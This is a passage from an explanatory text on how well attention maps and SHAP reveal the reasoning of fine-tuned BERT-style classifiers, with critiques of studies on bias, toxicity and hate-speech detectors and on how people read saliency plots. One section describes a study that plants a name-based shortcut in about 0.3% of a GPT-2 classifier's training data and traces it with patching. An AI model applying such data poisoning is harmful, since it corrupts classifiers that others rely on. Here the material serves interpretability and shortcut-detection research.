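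Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are correct. Sometimes it follows from the mathematics. With a blank input of zeros, integrated gradients and gradient × input had the same precision in all of Bastings and colleagues' BERT tests, and both were mostly wrong. For Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear probe, SHAP and two gradient methods reduce to the same formula. On their other probe, the correlations among these three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlations with the measured effects.

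Two methods can also agree by chance. If each picks three words at random from a text of ten, they share at least one word 71% of the time. A chance match is even more likely when a BertViz user looks through 144 heads for one that matches the SHAP plot.

Attention and SHAP can also agree because they make the same mistake. In the review with the planted pair, SHAP ranks "superb" first. Some head may well attend strongly from [CLS] to "superb" too, because the classifier needs sentiment words to classify ordinary reviews. Both tools would then point to a word that made no difference to the label. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" and running the classifier again would reveal the mistake.

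## What the tools can show about a fine-tuned model's reasoning

Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" tests a claim about one word in one review, but people who use attention maps and SHAP plots often want to draw broader conclusions. If a plot highlights the word "claims" in a sentence that a news-bias detector has flagged, a reader may conclude that the detector is sensitive to that word in general, that it follows a rule about the word, or even that it distrusts the speaker as an editor would. The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest.

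| Claim | Evidence it needs | What attention offers | What SHAP offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Claims" raised this sentence's score | The score of the same sentence with another word in that place | Heads that may have passed on information from the word | The word's average effect over masked versions |
| The detector relies on "claims" in general | The same replacement in many sentences, compared with other edits | Very little | Words worth testing |
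| The detector applies a particular rule | Sentences on which rival rules give different labels, and interventions inside the network if the claim concerns its internal steps | Heads worth testing | Words the rule might involve |
| The detector reasons like a person | Human-like answers and mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of text, and similar intermediate steps | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

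SHAP comes closest to supporting the weakest claim, but it can still mislead. In "not very good", "good" had a positive SHAP value even though adding it to "not very" lowered the score. One extra run of the classifier, without the word, shows whether adding it raises or lowers the score.

Averaging a word's SHAP values over many texts does not by itself show how much the model relies on that word in general, because the average still depends on the masker and includes the word's share of interactions with the words that usually surround it. Claims about the model's rules are even harder to support, because classifiers with different rules can have the same SHAP values.

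### Larger SHAP values for wrong predictions

In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) used SHAP to compare bias-detector and DA-RoBERTa, two models that label news sentences as biased or unbiased. DA-RoBERTa had extra pretraining on text closer to the task. Ghosh computed SHAP values for the probability of "biased" on up to 100 correctly flagged sentences, 100 wrongly flagged ones and 100 that the detector correctly left unflagged.

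For bias-detector, SHAP values were larger on average in wrongly flagged sentences than in correctly flagged ones. DA-RoBERTa showed the opposite pattern. Ghosh concludes that bias-detector responds to strong but misleading cues, while DA-RoBERTa's explanations align better with correct predictions.

However, the SHAP calculation doesn't use the correct label. The values add up to the detector's output minus the base value, so they reflect its score and not whether the score is right. If the experts relabelled a sentence that bias-detector had wrongly flagged, it would then count as correctly flagged, but its SHAP values would stay the same.

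Part of the difference between the detectors may follow directly from their scores. On wrongly flagged sentences, bias-detector gave "biased" an average probability of 0.796, compared with 0.673 for DA-RoBERTa. Unless the base values differ, the SHAP values for the words in a sentence therefore have a larger sum, on average, for bias-detector. Their average size was also larger, at 0.0354 compared with 0.0215.

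The average size of the words' contributions, ignoring sign, also grows when some words raise the probability and others lower it. Suppose two ten-word sentences both raise the probability from a base value of 0.4 to 0.8. In the first, four words contribute 0.1 each and the rest contribute nothing, so the average size is 0.04. In the second, some words contribute a total of 0.7 and the others a total of −0.3, so the average size is 0.10.

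Something like this may have happened with bias-detector. "Said", "Tuesday" and "could" were among the words with the largest values in its wrongly flagged sentences, and all three counted against "biased". The detector was still confident, so positive values elsewhere or a high base value must have outweighed the negative ones. Ghosh suggests that this confidence points to interactions that word-level SHAP cannot capture. Such interactions may well exist, but the detector's confidence is not evidence of them.

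Ghosh also draws too much from the error counts. Bias-detector wrongly flagged 37 sentences and DA-RoBERTa only 12. Ghosh reports false positive rates of 15.6% and 5.7%, but these are shares of the 237 and 212 sentences selected for SHAP, and a false positive rate should be a share of all unbiased sentences. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply a test set of about 1,000 sentences, 441 of them unbiased, so we can calculate the actual rates.

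| | bias-detector | DA-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased sentences wrongly flagged | 37 of 441 (8.4%) | 12 of 441 (2.7%) |
| Biased sentences missed | 111 of 559 (19.9%) | 165 of 559 (29.5%) |
| All errors | 148 | 177 |

DA-RoBERTa raised 25 fewer false alarms than bias-detector but missed 54 more biased sentences. This could simply mean that it flags sentences less readily. Raising bias-detector's probability threshold would also reduce its false alarms and increase its misses, without changing how it processes context. Ghosh cites a significance test (p = 0.017) to support the difference in false alarms, but the test compares total errors, and bias-detector made fewer of those.

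There is also a problem with Ghosh's description of the baseline. Ghosh writes that the explainer used a background dataset, taken from the test set, to establish the detector's normal output. SHAP's *API Reference* describes maskers that average over such a dataset, but they are for tabular data. The study used the Text masker, whose settings, according to SHAP's documentation, cover only the tokenizer, the mask token and the output format, so it cannot take in other sentences. SHAP's text example, *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, also builds the explainer from a prediction function and a tokenizer or Text masker.

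Unless the study's code changed the masker, each detector's base value was its output on a row of mask tokens, not on ordinary news. The two detectors may have different base values, which would make the sizes of their SHAP values harder to compare.

SHAP did identify some words worth testing. "Illegal" had an average SHAP value of 0.35 in the sentences bias-detector flagged correctly and 0.14 in those it flagged wrongly, so the detector may respond to the word even in neutral reporting. Testing this would require rewriting neutral sentences without the word and comparing the scores.

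### Blaming the explanation for the model's mistake

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 online comments to detect toxic ones. On 4,000 test comments its accuracy was 94%, though a classifier that never flagged anything would have reached 92%. It wrongly flagged 118 harmless comments and missed 120 toxic ones. Because toxic comments were rare, it missed 38% of them but wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless ones. Dhara and Sheth compare the counts rather than these rates when they conclude that the classifier is not biased towards either kind of error.

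Dhara and Sheth then examined selected comments with SHAP and integrated gradients, favouring comments on which the classifier was confident. SHAP tended to highlight a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread the credit across more words. Dhara and Sheth find SHAP's focus intuitive when the classifier is right but treat it as a weakness of SHAP when the classifier is wrong. At one point they write that SHAP can misclassify a comment.

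A SHAP plot can be accurate even when the classification it explains is wrong. If a classifier flags a harmless sarcastic comment because it contains "deplorable", a plot that highlights "deplorable" accurately shows why. An explanation that spread the credit over the whole comment might look more sensible, but it would hide the classifier's mistake.

Dhara and Sheth conclude that reliance on isolated trigger words leads to false positives. This is plausible, but they chose to read individual cases instead of running faithfulness tests, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. Hand-picked cases also cannot show how many of the 118 false positives have this cause.

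### A shortcut that further tests confirmed

Attributions did lead Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) to a real shortcut, described in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and suspected that the classifier reacted to the names of social groups regardless of context. They picked 25 such names, including "muslim" and "black", from the most influential words in a simpler classifier that uses only word counts.

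One study examined BERT with an attribution method called sampling and occlusion (SOC). SOC replaces a word or phrase with padding tokens and measures the change in the score for "hate". It repeats this with different nearby words, drawn from a language model, and averages the changes. The 20 words with the highest average attributions included "Muslim", "jews" and "homosexuality", as well as slurs.

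Kennedy and colleagues then ran the classifier on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the group names and presumably no hate speech outside quotations. It labelled 22% of them as hate speech.

That result fits the hypothesis but does not isolate the cause, because news articles differ from Gab posts in many other ways. Retraining gave stronger evidence. In one version, the researchers removed the group names from all texts, both in training and in testing. In another, they kept the names but added a penalty to the training error:

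total error = ordinary error + α × Σ (SOC attribution of group name)², summed over the group names in the text

The penalty pushes the names' attributions towards zero, and α sets its strength. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Training | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group names removed | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty with α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
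| Penalty with α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

Removing the group names cut the share of news articles wrongly labelled as hate speech from 22% to 10%, so the names very probably caused many of the errors. It also made the classifier worse at finding real hate speech, where group names matter in combination with other words. The stronger penalty reduced the errors on news by about as much and weakened detection on Gab posts less.

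The accuracy on news is needed to show that the classifier relies less on the shortcut, because the penalty directly trains it to have low attributions for group names. The shortcut also depends on the training data. Without the penalty, a classifier trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, correctly classified 92.3% of a smaller set of news articles. The penalty raised this to 95.4%, a gain smaller than the usual variation between training runs without the penalty.

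### From a SHAP plot to a tested claim

In an example with invented numbers, a news-bias detector flags "The company claims a tax credit for each apprentice" as biased with a probability of 0.70, and SHAP gives "claims" the highest value. The word expresses doubt in "The company claims it pays its taxes", but not in the flagged sentence. This suggests the hypothesis that the detector responds to "claims" regardless of its meaning.

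We can test this by replacing "claims" with "receives". Suppose this lowers the log-odds from 0.85 to −1.20, and the probability to 0.23. Both versions are ordinary English with nearly the same meaning, so the result does not depend on how the detector handles mask tokens. Using "claims" instead of "receives" therefore changed the label of this sentence.

Replacing a word can expose a shortcut only if the correct label stays the same. In "The company claims it pays its taxes", changing "claims" to "says" removes the doubt, so even a good detector may lower its score.

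To support a conclusion about the detector in general, we need many more sentences, preferably ones we didn't use to form the hypothesis. If we chose the word "claims" because it had a high SHAP value in a few sentences, its effect in those sentences is likely to be larger than usual. We also need to know how much the score changes when we edit something else.

| Edit, each made in 200 unbiased sentences | Average change in log-odds | Labels changed |
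|---|---|---|
| "Claims" replaced by a neutral verb | −1.6 | 84 |
| Another word replaced by a synonym | −0.1 | 6 |
| A neutral verb replaced by "claims" | +1.5 | 71 |

If the changes in the top row have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for their average is about −1.8 to −1.4. Results like these would justify saying that the detector relies on "claims" in unbiased sentences, but not that it flags every sentence containing the word, because most labels stayed the same.

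*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this kind of test. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. Statistical tests then select the patterns that are associated with a particular label in the data. Another language model rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a third model checks that the meaning is preserved. If the drop in the classifier's probability for the associated label is both statistically significant and large enough, the classifier relies on the pattern.

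They applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset that has "contradiction" as one of its labels. Of ten patterns strongly associated with a label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern had "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It made the odds of "contradiction" ten times as high in the data, yet neither classifier relied on it. An association in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a classifier uses it.

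Dhara and Sheth took their comments from the Civil Comments dataset. On this dataset, both BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten patterns when the rewriting removed any that occurred together. Six of these patterns contained words for social groups, which fits what Kennedy and colleagues found on Gab.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 patterns of sentiment words in the movie reviews of SST-2 and IMDB and found that BERT relied on none of them. They take this as a sign that the method correctly rejects words that are part of the task. But the rewriting had to preserve the meaning, so it could replace "superb" with "excellent". An unchanged score then shows only that the classifier does not need that exact word, and it may still rely on words of praise.

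In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, six had changed which label was correct. Edits also often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of the pattern being tested.

### Testing a claim about the steps inside

None of these rewrites shows how the network gets from "claims" to the label. A user might suspect a particular head because BertViz shows a strong line from [CLS] to that word. Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention displays this way, as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

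Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, carried out such a test on a GPT-2 sentiment classifier. They planted a shortcut in only about 0.3% of the training reviews by inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. Inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive test reviews lowered accuracy on those reviews from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor's name into negative test reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.

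To find the parts responsible, they ran the classifier on a review with the actor's name and again with a random name of the same length. They then copied the output of one part, such as a head, from the second run into the first and measured how much the class scores changed. This method, called patching, gives the later layers an output that the network produced on a similar text, which is less artificial than setting the output to zero.

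A few heads in the last two layers had most of the direct effect. The most important was head 2 of layer 11, which also attended more strongly to the planted names than to random ones. Patching further back showed that these heads depended on the feed-forward blocks at the name's position, especially the one in the first layer. It appears that the early layers add information about the name, and the late heads carry it to the position where the classifier reads the label.

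Two further experiments support this account. When Eshuijs and colleagues patched only this route from a run with the "negative" actor into runs with a random name, accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11 points. Inserting the actor's name lowered it by 19.5 points, so the route accounts for a little over half the effect. With the late heads disabled, the planted names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original actors barely changed.

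Most of the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the "positive" actor, where accuracy was still 11 points lower than with the original actor. In positive reviews with the "negative" actor, the loss was less than a point. The disabled heads therefore explain the "negative" actor shortcut much better than the "positive" actor shortcut. Later layers may also compensate for disabled heads.

We could apply the same patching to "claims" by copying a head's output from the "receives" version of the sentence into the "claims" version. If the log-odds fell by 1.5, compared with 2.05 for the full replacement, that head would account for about three quarters of the difference. As with the rewrites, we would have to repeat this on many sentences before saying that the detector generally works this way.

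Eshuijs and colleagues also turned their findings into an attribution method. For the most influential heads, it uses attention weights and value vectors to calculate how much each token contributes to the class scores, as in the example with "awful" and [SEP], and adds up the results. The method separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, but needed one run of the model where LIME needed 3,000. It can credit a full stop for information collected from earlier words, and it may work less well for BERT, where every position can draw on the whole text.

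### Reasoning like a person

A SHAP plot that highlights the words a person would choose is weak evidence that the classifier reasons like that person, because many different rules could give those words high values. A better test uses texts on which human reasoning and a likely shortcut lead to different answers.

Ravuru and Srivastava included such a test for MNLI classifiers, using HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, so a classifier that relies on overlap does badly. For example, "The judge praised the lawyer" does not mean that the lawyer praised the judge, although the words are the same. BERT was right on about 84% of ordinary MNLI pairs but only 52% of HANS pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training against the shortcuts they had found raised BERT's HANS accuracy to 65%. RoBERTa reached 74% without such training.

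People have little trouble with the sentences in HANS, so BERT's high accuracy on MNLI did not come from human-like reasoning. A high score on HANS would not prove that a classifier reasons like a human, because it could avoid the shortcut HANS tests for and still use others.

### What readers see in the plots

Even a correct display can give readers the wrong idea. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 review sentences in which darker words supposedly mattered more to an AI system. They asked participants to rate how important one word in each sentence was to the system, from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so a word's length or meaning did not affect the right answer.

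Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Longer words also got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, perhaps because they cover a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. Some participants mixed in their own opinions. One gave a red full stop a rating of only 3 because they could not see why it would matter.

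This makes unfaithful explanations harder to notice. Readers may discount a plot's evidence that a classifier relies on punctuation, and they may overestimate the importance of a faintly coloured sentiment word. The effect of word length also appeared in a German version with a fact-checking task and in a version that used integrated gradients instead of random colours, but bar charts removed it.

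Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to readers. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with sentences from Wikipedia, using random colours for one group and real SHAP values for another. With random colours, people tended to rate the importance of "York" closer to that shown for "New", because the two words form a phrase. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important next to a darker one.

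With SHAP values, neighbouring words again affected the ratings, but this time the word on the right had the clearer influence within phrases. We can therefore expect some distortion in a coloured SHAP plot or attention heat map, but we cannot reliably correct for it. BertViz draws lines instead of colouring words, so these results may not apply to its displays.

Despite its title, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) did not use attention weights. Its "attention maps" are heat maps that highlight parts of bird photographs, and its classifier, VGG-16, is an image network without attention heads. One of its five methods was LIME, which is closer to SHAP than to BertViz.

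The study is still relevant to highlighting in general. In it, 180 students in nine groups predicted when the classifier would be right or wrong. Those who saw heat maps did no better than those who saw no explanations, but explanations that showed how a photograph would have to change to get a different label did help. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit from heat maps, but the result suggests that readers of a text classifier's output may learn more from a pair of sentences with different labels than from a coloured sentence.

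Sometimes people cannot read the plot. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, found that common SHAP and LIME plots garble words in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. The plotting software prints the letters in the wrong order and, in scripts with joined letters, breaks the joins. When Zia and Malik used a text-recognition program to read 200 labels in each language, its character error rates ranged from 82% to 98%.

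The SHAP values were correct. The fault is in Matplotlib, the library that draws the plots, so it would also affect a BERT classifier's plots, although Zia and Malik used simple word-based classifiers. Their list of affected types includes bar, waterfall and force plots, but not SHAP's coloured text plot, which a web browser displays.

Updating to Matplotlib 3.11.0 solves only part of the problem. It draws Arabic and Persian correctly by default, but it reverses the text in programs that already contain a common workaround, without giving an error message. For Urdu, the workaround was worse than no correction even before the update. Zia and Malik offer a package that draws the labels correctly in both versions. Anyone explaining a classifier in these languages should compare a few labels with the original text before interpreting the values next to them.
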